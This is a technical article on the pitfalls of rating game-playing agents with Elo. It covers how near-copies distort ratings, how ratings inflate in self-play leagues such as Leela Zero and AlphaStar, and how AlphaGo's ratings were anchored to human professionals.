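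Elo has since been used to select language-model agents. *RoboPhD* (2026) evolves agents that translate questions into database queries, and an agent wins by being more accurate than its opponent on the same questions. The paper lists the handling of rock-paper-scissors results as an advantage of Elo. Elo does produce a rating from such results, but the 99% cycle shows that the rating depends on how many agents of each kind are in the population, and an evolving population may contain many close relatives.

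### An experiment with eight clones

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, tested how well rating methods cope with near-identical agents. Their simulation had eight agents, 50 tasks and a known true ranking. Each task had its own ranking, made by randomly altering the true one. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method chose a task and two agents, received a noisy score for each agent and updated its overall ranking. For Elo, the higher score counted as a win.

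Lanctot and colleagues then added eight clones of randomly chosen agents. They placed each clone directly above or below its original in every task's ranking and gave it a slightly different average score. Each method now had to rank 16 agents, but the researchers measured only how well it ordered the original eight. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the wrong order, averaged over all the rounds.

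| Method | Eight agents | With eight clones added |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Ranked Pairs | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 11.6% |

The last three methods have mathematical guarantees against exact copies, but they made more errors than Elo both with and without the clones. On a measure that focuses on the top three agents, Elo's error rose from 0.009 to 0.017 but was still lower than theirs.

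Much of the increase in error probably comes from having fewer comparisons per agent, rather than from cloning itself. The number of rounds stayed at 10,000 while the number of agents doubled, so with random selection each agent appeared in half as many comparisons. The error of the average-score method grew by roughly the same proportion as Elo's, even though an agent's average score does not depend on which other agents are present.

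The experiment was also a mild test because the task rankings mostly agreed, which left little inconsistency for the clones to magnify. The researchers cloned agents at random, whereas a training run may save dozens of checkpoints with the same weakness. The agents also never played each other. The results suggest that Elo is robust to a moderate number of scattered near-copies when the agents have a fairly consistent order, but they are weak evidence about a self-play pool with strong cycles.

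### Which agents count as copies

Removing copies from a pool requires a rule for recognising them, and names are unreliable. In a 2011 forum post, *CCRL rating lists updated (9th July 2011)*, JVMerlino explained that CCRL, a group that rates chess engines, leaves duplicate versions of an engine out of its default list but includes every version tested in its complete list. Ovyron, in *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated*, asked whether a programmer could get one engine onto CCRL's "pure" list several times by changing its name. Hiding duplicates from a published list does not change the ratings if their games remain in the fit.

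Comparing results is better, but it takes many games. With 100 games per pairing, the difference between two checkpoints' scores against the same opponent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points near 50%, so two checkpoints that really differ by 5 points could easily look the same. The comparison also covers only the opponents in the pool, and two agents with identical results against them may do very differently against a new opponent.

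Near-copies also require a measure of closeness. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studies this for elections, where two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. One of his measures is the share of voters who would have to be removed for two candidates to be perfect clones. The other is the average number of places per voter that the two would have to move to become neighbours.

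Measures of how close two candidates are to being clones can disagree. In Delemazure's example with ten voters and 100 candidates, nine voters rank two candidates next to each other and the tenth puts them almost at opposite ends. Removing the tenth voter would make them clones, but keeping all ten would require an average of 9.8 moves per voter. Making another pair clones would require removing four of the ten voters, or an average of only 0.4 moves per voter. The same choice between measures arises for checkpoints, because two may get the same results against nearly every opponent and very different results against one, or slightly different results against many.

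Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, three voting rules that are immune to perfect clones can all lose that immunity when the clones are only near-perfect, however close they are. But in his data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small-group deliberations, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the winner.

### When copies should count

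Balduzzi and colleagues argue that redundant data should make no difference to an evaluation. In their example, agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, so C goes from last to first even though the test measures nothing new. Researchers often cannot tell in advance which tasks or agents are redundant, so they would prefer a method that adjusts for redundancy automatically.

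*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that a method which ignores repeated tasks does not let the evaluator mark some tasks as more important. The same objection applies to opponents. If most players on a public server use the same opening strategy, an agent that beats it will win more games there, and a rating meant to predict success on that server should reflect this.

In the 99% cycle with ten copies of C, B scores 90% against the rest of the pool and A scores 10%. Elo correctly rates B higher for this pool, and is wrong only about what happens when B plays A. The pool's proportions are meaningful if they match how often an agent will meet each kind of opponent in actual use. Proportions that depend on how many checkpoints a training run saved at each stage are not meaningful, unless the purpose is to measure performance against that particular set of training opponents.

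Researchers who can identify k copies of an agent in a pool can keep them all and give each copy's games 1/k of the usual weight in the fit. For exact copies, this restores the ratings the pool would have had with only one copy, and it still uses all the games. Researchers who know how common each kind of opponent is in actual play can set the weights to match.

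## Rating inflation inside training leagues

During training, new agents keep joining the pool, and each gets its rating from games against its predecessors and other related agents. Their ratings can rise without a matching improvement in their results against opponents outside the pool, which is called rating inflation. An agent's rating can also fall while it plays as well as before.

### Ratings built link by link

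The cheapest way to rate a growing series of checkpoints is to play each new one against the one before it and add the result to a running total. After n versions, the latest rating is

r_n = r_0 + g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n

where g_k is the rating gap implied by version k's match against version k − 1. No games in this schedule connect distant versions, so nothing corrects the total if the gaps fail to add up, as they do in the earlier 75% example.

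Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess, rated its networks in this way in 2018. In May of that year Albert Silver (2018), in *LCZero*, a thread on a computer chess forum, reported hundreds of games between three of the networks. (He is not the Silver of the AlphaGo papers.)

| Network | Official rating | Rating from direct matches |
|---|---|---|
| 223 | 0 | 0 |
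| 253 | +241 | −8 |
| 303 | +311 | −57 |

According to the official ratings, network 303 should have scored 86% against network 223, but the direct matches imply about 42%. The developers had made many changes to the program between these networks, and forum users suspected serious bugs, so non-additive results may not be the main cause of the gap. The official matches also varied the openings by choosing some moves at random, while another tester in the thread used a short book of standard openings. One participant pointed out that a fixed book hides any progress a network has made in choosing its openings. Albert Silver watched the games and saw network 303 repeatedly neglect its king's safety, which suggests that it had really become weaker.

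Chance errors accumulate along the chain too. Borrmann (2018) simulated 100 successive networks, each about one point better than the last, in *Self Elo*, a post on the project's mailing list. Each network played 450 games against its predecessor, and 40% of the games were draws. Each match has a standard error of about 13 points. The errors are independent, so after 100 matches the total has a standard error of about 127 points, more than the 100 points of real progress. The measured rating would end below its starting value about one time in five.

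The project accepted every new network, even those that lost their match, so the errors could push the curve either way. LCZero's *Lc0 training* (2018), an article on the project's blog, reports that the self-play rating fell a long way between networks 21600 and 21900. Over the same stretch, two outside estimates were flat or rising. One came from games against other chess engines with known ratings, and the other from games against Stockfish 9 in which Leela could examine only 100 positions per move. At Borrmann's rate of error, 300 links have a standard error of about 220 points, so noise alone could produce a large fall. The article tells readers to ignore short-term movements in the self-play curve.

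*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) found a similar conflict in Connect Four on a 5×5 board, where the rating calculated during training fell even though the network's prediction errors also fell. The study therefore compared its training methods in a round robin among the final agents from every run and a player that moved at random. According to the study, this tournament is more informative than the training ratings, which are biased by self-play. Researchers could also hold such tournaments at intervals during training, but the study reports that this would take a very large amount of computation.

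### How promotion selects lucky results

Many projects keep a new network only if it beats the current best one by a set margin. This rule, called gating, biases ratings upward because lucky results count toward the rating and unlucky ones are discarded.

Leela Zero, a volunteer reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, required a new network to win 55% of its games against the current best. In a 2018 forum thread, *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a user called jlt worked out what happens when two equally strong networks play 400 games. The new network wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. About once in 39 tries, it wins at least the required 220 games and is then rated at least 35 Elo points above a network that is just as good.

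The same calculation works for candidates slightly weaker or stronger than the current best. The last column gives the average gain the project would record for candidates that pass.

| Candidate's true lead | Chance of passing | Average recorded gain |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.1% | 39 |
| 0 | 2.6% | 41 |
| 20 | 21% | 44 |
| 50 | 82% | 56 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 100 |

Ratings inflate little when training progresses quickly, since a network that is 100 points better passes whether or not it is lucky. The bias grows as training slows down, because lucky results make up a larger share of the promotions when real improvements are rare. If learning stopped and every candidate were only as strong as the current best, the scale would still rise by about 41 points for every 39 candidates, or roughly one point per candidate. In the discussion of Borrmann's post, another participant argued that this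 bias was likely to affect Leela Zero because most of its candidates failed.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) used the same rule in an experiment on a 9×9 Go board. They trained a version of Leela Zero to maximise its margin of victory instead of its chance of winning. The rating scale started with a random network at zero, and each new network's rating came only from its promotion match. They state that this method "clearly yields a positive bias". One of the last networks promoted had an internal rating of 4,720. For a better estimate, they used the existing ratings of networks from SAI, their own conventionally trained Go program, and put the same network at roughly 2,950 on that scale.

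The two scales may not share a zero, so the difference of 1,770 points is only a rough measure of inflation. The outside estimate also depends on which opponent one believes. The best network's scores against four SAI networks imply four different ratings:

| SAI opponent's rating | Score against it | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 98.5% | 2,727 |
| 2500 | 92.5% | 2,936 |
| 3000 | 48.0% | 2,986 |
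| 3500 | 15.5% | 3,205 |

The implied ratings rise steadily with the opponent's strength, possibly because SAI's scale, which comes from its own training run, is also stretched. All four implied ratings are still more than 1,500 points below the internal figure. The best network also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, partly because it often tried to turn a balanced position into a big win and lost the game instead.

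Pasqualini and colleagues decided beforehand to stop training after 40 cycles without a promotion. Under the 55% rule, a program that had stopped improving would still have about a 65% chance of at least one lucky promotion within 40 cycles. The stopping rule can therefore keep a run going for some time after the program stops improving, and each lucky promotion makes the curve look as if the extra training helped.

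Playing more than one match reduces the problem. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network first, then replaced it with a larger one after the larger network had passed two matches against it. If Leela Zero had required two separate passes, an equally strong network would have passed both about once in 1,500 tries instead of once in 39. A project can also remove the bias from the recorded gain by playing a fresh match after promotion and using only that match for the rating, because its result is as likely to be unlucky as lucky.

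### Leela Zero and ELF v0

In 2018 the Leela Zero project also played its networks against ELF v0, a network that Facebook had released with its Go program ELF OpenGo. ELF v0 never changed, so matches against it provide a check on the project's rating scale. The project calculated ELF's rating by taking the current Leela Zero network's rating and adding the gap implied by ELF's score against it. On 30 July, for example, ELF scored 79.5% against a network rated 11,844, which implies a lead of about 236 points and a rating of 12,080.

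A forum user called Uberdude collected these results in the thread that chut started. The last column is the difference between the two ratings.

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Its rating | ELF's score | ELF's implied rating | ELF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 130.5 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 | 468 |
| 5 May | 136 | 10,959 | 94% | 11,444 | 485 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 | 375 |
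| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 | 168 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 | 236 |
| 16 August | 166 | 12,065 | 74.0% | 12,247 | 182 |
| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 | 146 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points. ELF's implied rating rose by 882 points in the same period, although the ELF network did not change. Leela Zero therefore gained only 232 points on ELF, about a fifth of its rating increase. Uberdude concluded that the scale was inflated by a factor of about five.

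The factor depends on the dates chosen. From 5 May to 29 July, Leela Zero's rating rose by 847 points and ELF's lead shrank by 317, which gives a factor of 2.7. The matches were also short enough for chance to affect the results. If each had 400 games, the 232-point gain has a standard error of about 42 points. Uberdude could see only the last 100 matches on the project's website, and he left one further row incomplete because he was unsure which network had played. The comparison also used only one opponent, ELF, which was not entirely independent of Leela Zero because Leela Zero's training data included some of ELF's self-play games.

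The network size changed between the two late July rows. Network 157 was the best of the 15-block networks, where a block is a group of layers, and network 159 was an early 20-block one. Network 159's rating was 38 points higher, but ELF's lead over it was 68 points larger, so it was probably weaker than network 157.

Leela Zero did improve despite the inflation, and it later overtook ELF. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced the program KataGo, used about 21,000 games to rate ELF and about every fifth Leela Zero network from number 30 to number 225 in one pool with KataGo's networks. The last several Leela Zero networks were rated well above ELF. However, the comparison favoured them because both programs were given the same number of search steps, although Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep as ELF's and slower to run.

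The forum users disagreed about the cause of the inflation. A user called moha blamed luck in the promotion matches. The arithmetic supports this. About 28 promotions separate networks 130.5 and 159, and the scale rose by an average of 39 points per promotion. If each promoted network was really about 8 points better than the last, as the results against ELF suggest, promotion under the 55% rule would add an average of about 42 points to the scale. Luck alone could account for the whole discrepancy, provided the project tested about 15 candidates for every one it promoted. The comparison is rough because the project did not always apply the rule. For example, it promoted the first 20-block network at a rating 31 points below its predecessor's.

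Bill Spight, another participant, thought that Leela Zero's networks had learned to beat closely related networks. He thought they kept improving at skills they shared, but also shared weaknesses that ELF could exploit. No Leela Zero network would exploit these weaknesses, so training would not remove them and the internal ratings would not reflect them. Results from car racing suggest that agents adapt to their training partners. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained together learned to coordinate with each other, but that this coordination failed with other drivers. To avoid this, its main agent was trained against past copies of itself 75% of the time and against a fixed set of 20 varied drivers the rest of the time.

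New games between Leela Zero's own networks could show whether the inflation came from luck or from networks learning to beat their relatives. If it came from luck, which does not carry over into new games, network 159 would beat network 130 by much less than the scale predicts. If the networks had learned to beat their relatives, network 159 would keep its large lead in these games and lose it only against outsiders. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper also gives self-play bias as a reason for unrealistically high ratings.

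### How exploiters lower ratings

Some training leagues include exploiters, which are agents trained to find another agent's weaknesses. When an exploiter joins the pool, it can lower the other agent's rating even though that agent plays as before.

Suppose a main agent beats an old checkpoint 75% of the time, which gives it a rating lead of 191 points. An exploiter then joins, beats the main agent 75% of the time, and loses to the old checkpoint 75% of the time. In a round robin with 100 games per pair, each player wins 100 of its 200 games, so all three get the same rating and the main agent's lead over the old checkpoint falls to zero.

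If the main agent then learns to beat the exploiter 75% of the time, the pool matches the earlier 75% example, and the main agent leads the old checkpoint by 131 points. Its rating relative to the old checkpoint would collapse and then recover, even though the main agent scored 75% against that checkpoint throughout. The recovery is inflation if nobody outside the league uses the exploiter's strategy, because the rating has risen without any effect on outside results. If some outside opponents do use it, the main agent has become better against them. A league that saves many similar exploiters gives this one weakness more weight, as with other near-copies.

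### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, in a league of this kind. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe twelve agents that trained for 44 days. Each began as a network that imitated human players, and each regularly added frozen copies of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. StarCraft has three playable races, so there were three agents, or sets of agents, for each role:

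| Role | Number | Opponents | Return to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and all past players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if the current ones are too strong | After each saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% chance after each saved copy |

A main agent spent 35% of its training in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. It spent the remaining 15% against past main agents that it could no longer beat and against past main exploiters. A main exploiter joined the league as a frozen player when it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached its time limit. A league exploiter joined when it beat every player in the league at that rate or reached its own time limit.

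If the league had drawn past players at random, main agents would have wasted many games on opponents they always beat. Vinyals and colleagues instead made the chance that agent A meets opponent B proportional to a function of x, the probability that A beats B. The usual function was

f(x) = (1 − x)^c

where a larger c concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents. With c at 1, an opponent that A beats half the time is five times as likely to come up as one that A beats 90% of the time. An opponent that A always beats never comes up. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

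Ratings computed from these training games would have reflected both a player's strength and its unusual schedule. Vinyals and colleagues instead analyzed a round robin of all the league's players. They added the game's built-in bots and set the Elite bot's rating to zero. Their comparisons of training methods use a different scale, on which a bot that takes no actions is rated zero and the Elite bot 603. The formula for the league ratings, as printed, also uses e in place of 10, so a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 73%, compared with 91% on the usual scale.

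Inside the league, the main agents' ratings rose steadily while those of the main exploiters fell. Each main exploiter started again from the imitation network, so later ones may have trained just as well but faced stronger main agents. Vinyals and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit. The league contained about three million cycles of three players, at least one of them an exploiter, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone, so the main agents could be ranked in a nearly consistent order.

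To check the internal ratings, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 more agents outside the league, each following a hand-picked strategy such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents did steadily better against them as training went on. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the league ratings because the main agents never trained against these opponents. The test was not fully independent, though, because both sets of agents came from the same imitation of human play and the same learning method.

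In smaller experiments, the researchers compared four ways to choose opponents. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test agents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, chosen evenly | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
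| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Latest version and harder past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The agent that trained only against its latest version had a rating just 21 points below the best, but it had forgotten how to beat at least one of its past versions and lost to it more often than it won. An agent trained against past versions chosen with equal probability was rated 376 points lower but did much better against its hardest opponent. A rating reflects overall results against the pool, so losing badly to one opponent hardly changes it.

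Adding exploiters to the training league raised the main agent's rating against the test agents from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Exploiters can therefore lower a main agent's rating inside the league while improving its results in a separate test. The league as a whole also became harder to exploit. The three versions scored 6%, 35% and 62% on a scale where 50% means that two populations are equal when each uses its least exploitable mix of players. However, the test set may have favoured the full league, because it consisted of the 17 held-out agents and 40 early players from a full league run, half of them league exploiters.

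No human played in the league, so its ratings could not be used to compare AlphaStar with human players. DeepMind therefore entered it anonymously on Battle.net, the official online ladder, against players who had consented. The imitation network averaged a ladder rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. The final agents for the three races were rated 6,275 (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran) and 5,835 (Zerg), above 99.8% of ranked players.

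Each final agent's rating came from only 30 games, starting from an estimate based on 60 games played by an earlier version. The researchers tested their rating calculation on a professional player's last 200 matches and got 6,334, while the ladder's average for him was 6,336. They point out that games against opponents who do not know that they are facing AlphaStar do not measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

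### Internal and human ratings in capture the flag

DeepMind's earlier capture-the-flag project used separate ratings for training and evaluation. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* describes 30 agents that learned a version of Quake III Arena together, in teams of two. The training program calculated their Elo ratings from the training games as they took place. It used these ratings to choose well-matched players for each game and to decide which agents to overwrite.

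The program treated a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings. It periodically compared two agents by predicting the result of a match between two copies of the first and two copies of the second. An agent lost the comparison if the other agent's team had at least a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a rating gap of 147 points between the teams, or 74 between the two agents. The losing agent then copied the other's network, training settings and internal rewards, which are the points an agent gives itself for events such as picking up a flag. The program then changed some of these values at random.

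One comparison run trained a single agent, with copies of it filling all four places in every game. The researchers could not calculate an Elo rating during that run because the players were identical.

To measure progress, the researchers held separate games between saved agents, scripted bots and 40 people with experience of this kind of game. They drew the members of both teams at random and fixed the rating of one bot, Bot 4, at 1000. Each person played only a few games, so the researchers pooled the people into a strong group, the top 20% by individual results, and an average group. The trained agents were rated well above both groups. If the researchers used the same games to select and rate the strong group, luck helped some people into it, so its rating is slightly too high and the agents' lead over it looks smaller than it was.

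In a further test, two professional game testers studied one fixed pair of agents throughout. On a single complex map, which the agents had not seen in training, the testers learned the agents' favourite routes, drew their own maps and were winning consistently after six hours. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents' rating came from games on randomly generated maps with random teams, so it could not measure how well they would do against a team that had studied the map.

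### How recent leagues use and report ratings

Internal ratings still determine which agents enter a league. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent, trains partly against a league of fixed size. At each checkpoint, the current agent plays every member and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own Elo is higher. The ratings depend on the margin of victory as well as how often an agent wins. To keep the opponents varied, the agent also trains against deliberately flawed players and a longer history of its own checkpoints.

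In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026), a new agent joins the opponent pool when its Elo exceeds the current best agent's by 10 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 51.4%. This threshold is much lower than Leela Zero's. If the comparison rested on 400 games without draws, an agent only as good as the current best would pass more than a quarter of the time. A low threshold does little harm if its purpose is to supply varied opponents, but it is a problem if someone measures progress by the number of admitted agents or the sum of their 10-point steps.

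Other projects calculate ratings only after training. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, plays its saved checkpoints against a fixed pool and fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. It reports the ratings alongside the table of win rates they summarise. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but the table contains exceptions that a single rating curve would hide.

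*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, states that its Elo ratings apply within the benchmark, not to the game's online ladder. It trains agents with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams of Pokémon and compares each agent only with others that trained on the same number. Ratings for different numbers of teams therefore come from separate pools and are not comparable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives separate Elo plots for populations trained by five methods, including an AlphaStar-style league with one main agent and three exploiters on each side. If the ratings in each plot were fitted only to that population, they are not comparable across plots either.

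*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rates its agent on the human ladder of Generals.io, an online strategy game. The agent won 946 of 1,147 games (82.5%), including 69.6% of its games against humans rated 100 or above. The paper also recalculated the whole ladder with different rating systems and step sizes, and the agent came first each time. With Elo, it led by 154 points at a step size of 10, 137 at 20 and 156 at 40. A larger step size bases each rating on fewer recent games, so the probability that another player's true rating was at least as high rose from 0.3% to 6% to 25%.

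## How AlphaGo's ratings were anchored to human players

AlphaGo Zero played no humans in its published evaluation, so its rating on a human scale comes from games between programs and fifteen games that two earlier versions of AlphaGo played against professionals. AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent, by contrast, played on human ladders and got their ratings from their own games against people.

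A human anchor sets the overall level of a rating scale, but it does not correct errors in the rating differences between programs. Suppose that in the earlier 75% example C is a professional rated 2900, and that A and C have each played only B. The fit then rates A at 3282, which is 191 points higher than the 3091 that direct games between A and C would give, even though C's rating is correct.

Errors also accumulate along a chain of comparisons, as they did in Leela Chess Zero's ratings. Random errors partly cancel, but if inflation widens each of four rating gaps by 50 points, the last rating is 200 points too high.

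### Fan Hui and the 2016 scale

Silver and colleagues rated the original AlphaGo in the same tournament as the variants discussed earlier, where each program had at most five seconds per move. They anchored the ratings to the published rating of 2908 held by Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion. In October 2015 he played ten games against the distributed version of AlphaGo, which ran on many machines. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones. The researchers added these ten results to the tournament results and fitted all the ratings together with Coulom's program.

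Distributed AlphaGo came out at 3140, which is 232 points above Fan Hui. The score of 8–2 on its own implies a gap of

400 × log10(8/2) ≈ 241 points

The small difference probably comes from the prior in Coulom's program. Fan Hui played no other program, so his score against AlphaGo sets the position of the whole scale. After eight wins in ten games, a 95% interval for AlphaGo's true win rate runs from 49% to 94%, which corresponds to a rating difference of −7 to 488 points. The ten games are therefore barely enough to show that AlphaGo was the stronger player, and the same uncertainty applies to every program's place on the human scale. If AlphaGo had won one more game, all the programs' ratings would have been about 140 points higher, including that of GnuGo, a much weaker program.

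The estimated rating gap also depends on which games are counted. Fan Hui and DeepMind had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won all of those, so they alone yield no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap, while the informal games alone imply a gap of only 70 points. Each player had an hour plus three extra periods of 30 seconds in the formal games, but only the 30-second periods in the informal games. Both of Fan Hui's wins came at the faster pace, but this could easily be luck. If the pace made no difference, both wins would still fall in the same set of five games, formal or informal, about 44% of the time.

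Silver and colleagues state that they ignored differences in time control, although AlphaGo had far more time against Fan Hui than the five seconds per move it had against other programs. More search time usually makes a program stronger, but Fan Hui would also have played worse at five seconds per move, so the error could go in either direction. The paper gives the same ratings, 3140 for distributed AlphaGo and 2890 for the single-machine version, in separate tests at two seconds per move, so the ratings don't describe AlphaGo's strength at any particular time per move.

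The paper's formula for the chance of winning also needs correcting. It is printed as a logistic function with base e and a constant of 1/400, which would give a player rated 230 points higher a 64% chance of winning. The paper gives 79% for that gap, which is correct if the base is 10, so the ratings are on the usual Elo scale.

Fan Hui's games could not correct the gaps between the programs' ratings. Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs, which shows that it was much stronger but gives little information about how much. The researchers also had AlphaGo play programs that started with four extra stones, and rated each program with this handicap as a separate player. Crazy Stone with four stones was rated 364 points below AlphaGo, which predicts that AlphaGo would win 89% of their games. It won 77%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 84%. Against Zen with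 four stones, the ratings predict 94% and AlphaGo won 86%. The ratings were fitted to all the results together, including different results that other variants of AlphaGo had against the same opponents.

Human ranks give a rough check on the lower part of the scale. Crazy Stone and Zen had reached the amateur rank of 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server, and the program Pachi had reached 2 dan. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 points, so a difference of four ranks should be about 920 points. But they rated Crazy Stone only 631 points above Pachi, and Zen only 590. The versions on KGS may have differed from those in the tournament, but the rating gap between two programs need not match the gap between humans of the same ranks.

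### The chain to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind built three more versions over the next two years. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero then learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues held another tournament, at five seconds per move, to rate these versions, and reported the results in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They call the version that beat Fan Hui AlphaGo Fan.

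The researchers anchored this tournament's ratings by fixing AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo at their 2016 values, which kept both the gaps between those programs and the position of the scale unchanged. They also included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

| Link in the chain | Rating gap | Human games in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui (2,908) to AlphaGo Fan (3,144) | 236 | Ten against Fan Hui |
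| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee (3,739) | 595 | Indirectly, five between AlphaGo Lee and Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master (4,858) | 1,119 | None |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero (5,185) | 327 | None |

According to the paper, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias" without the human matches. The matches correct for this by providing a second estimate of the rating gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. Each program won 80% of its games against its human opponent, which implies that the gap between the programs equals the gap between Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. If games between the programs imply a larger gap, the fitted gap falls between the two estimates.

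This correction depends on very few games. AlphaGo Fan's rating was already fixed, so its match with Fan Hui could not change the later versions' ratings. The five games against Lee Sedol could, but only if his rating comes from outside the tournament. Otherwise, they determine only his own rating. AlphaGo's 4–1 win is compatible with it being anywhere from 88 points weaker than Lee to 570 points stronger.

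Even so, five games can noticeably change a rating when the programs' own match is one-sided. In an invented example, AlphaGo Fan is fixed at 3140, Lee Sedol is fixed at 3500, and AlphaGo Lee wins 99 of 100 games against AlphaGo Fan. The games between programs alone would put AlphaGo Lee at 3938, and the human games alone would put it at 3741. A maximum-likelihood fit to all 105 games gives about 3870.

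There are no human games to correct the largest gap in the chain, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master. The gap is also hard to measure with games between programs, because it is 1,119 points wide and no other program in the tournament was rated between the two. With a gap that size, AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 630. In a match of 1,000 games, one win for AlphaGo Lee would imply a gap of 1,200 points, two would imply 1,079 and three would imply 1,009. A few upsets, or the prior, can therefore shift the ratings of both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero by more than 100 points.

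The paper does not list AlphaGo Master's 60 wins against professionals among the human results used in the fit. Adding them would have set a minimum for its rating but no maximum, because 60 straight wins are compatible with any sufficiently large rating gap. The lower end of a 95% interval for that gap is 477 points. If all the opponents were rated 3,600, AlphaGo Master's minimum rating would be roughly 4,080, almost 800 points below its published rating.

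AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee has the same limitation. The version that played was a smaller one trained for three days, which Silver and colleagues plot at about 4,500. A player with that rating would win all 100 games about 29% of the time, so the result is consistent with the plotted rating. But it is also consistent with a much higher one, and the lower end of the interval implied by the result is only 566 points above AlphaGo Lee.

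The last link is better supported. The 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master predicts that AlphaGo Zero would score 87% against AlphaGo Master. In a separate 100-game match between them, with two hours of thinking time per player, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games and lost 11. That implies a gap of 363 points, with an interval from 256 to 470, which is consistent with the tournament result. However, the match tests only this link, and the two programs are closely related, with the same network design and search method.

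### Reading 5,185 beside a professional's rating

*Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post published on a computer science blog two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, accepts the rating of 5,185 without question and describes it as more than 1,500 points above the best human players on the scale used in Go. Under the Elo formula, a 1,500-point gap means that the best human would win about one game in 5,600. Nobody has tested such a prediction, and doing so would require a match of many thousands of games.

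The results support the claim that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than any human, since AlphaGo Master did not lose to the professionals and AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by a wide margin. The size of the lead is much less certain, because 1,446 of AlphaGo Zero's points come from the two rating gaps above AlphaGo Lee. If games between related programs inflated those gaps by 20%, the corrected rating would be about 4,940. With a factor of 2.7, the lower of the two inflation factors for Leela Zero, it would be about 4,275. That would still be well above the best humans, and it is probably far too low, because the Leela Zero project added up the results of promotion matches while DeepMind fitted ratings to a tournament.

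A difference between two professionals' ratings is better supported, because they usually share many opponents and often play each other. But Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model for human Go, among other games, so even perfectly measured human ratings might not correctly predict results between players 1,500 points apart.

AlphaGo Zero's bare network, rated 3,055, is 147 points above Fan Hui, which suggests it would beat him 70% of the time. That prediction also comes entirely from games against other programs.

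### One program with three human ratings

The choice of anchor can matter more than the number of games. Researchers later trained a replica of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. With 800 simulations per move, the replica had never played a human or any well-known open-source program of its own strength, but it had played GnuGo and Pachi, which both have human ranks on the KGS Go server.

One set of estimates converts one of those program ranks to the European Go Federation's scale and adds the replica's lead over that program. It then converts the result to the scale of the worldwide Go Ratings list, which supplied Fan Hui's 2908, using a leading European professional who has a rating on both scales.

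| Program used as the anchor | Its European rating | Replica's lead in program games | Replica's worldwide rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2200 | 1,868 | 3813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 2400 at most | 1,230 | 3419 |
| GnuGo | 1050 | 2,099 | 3174 |

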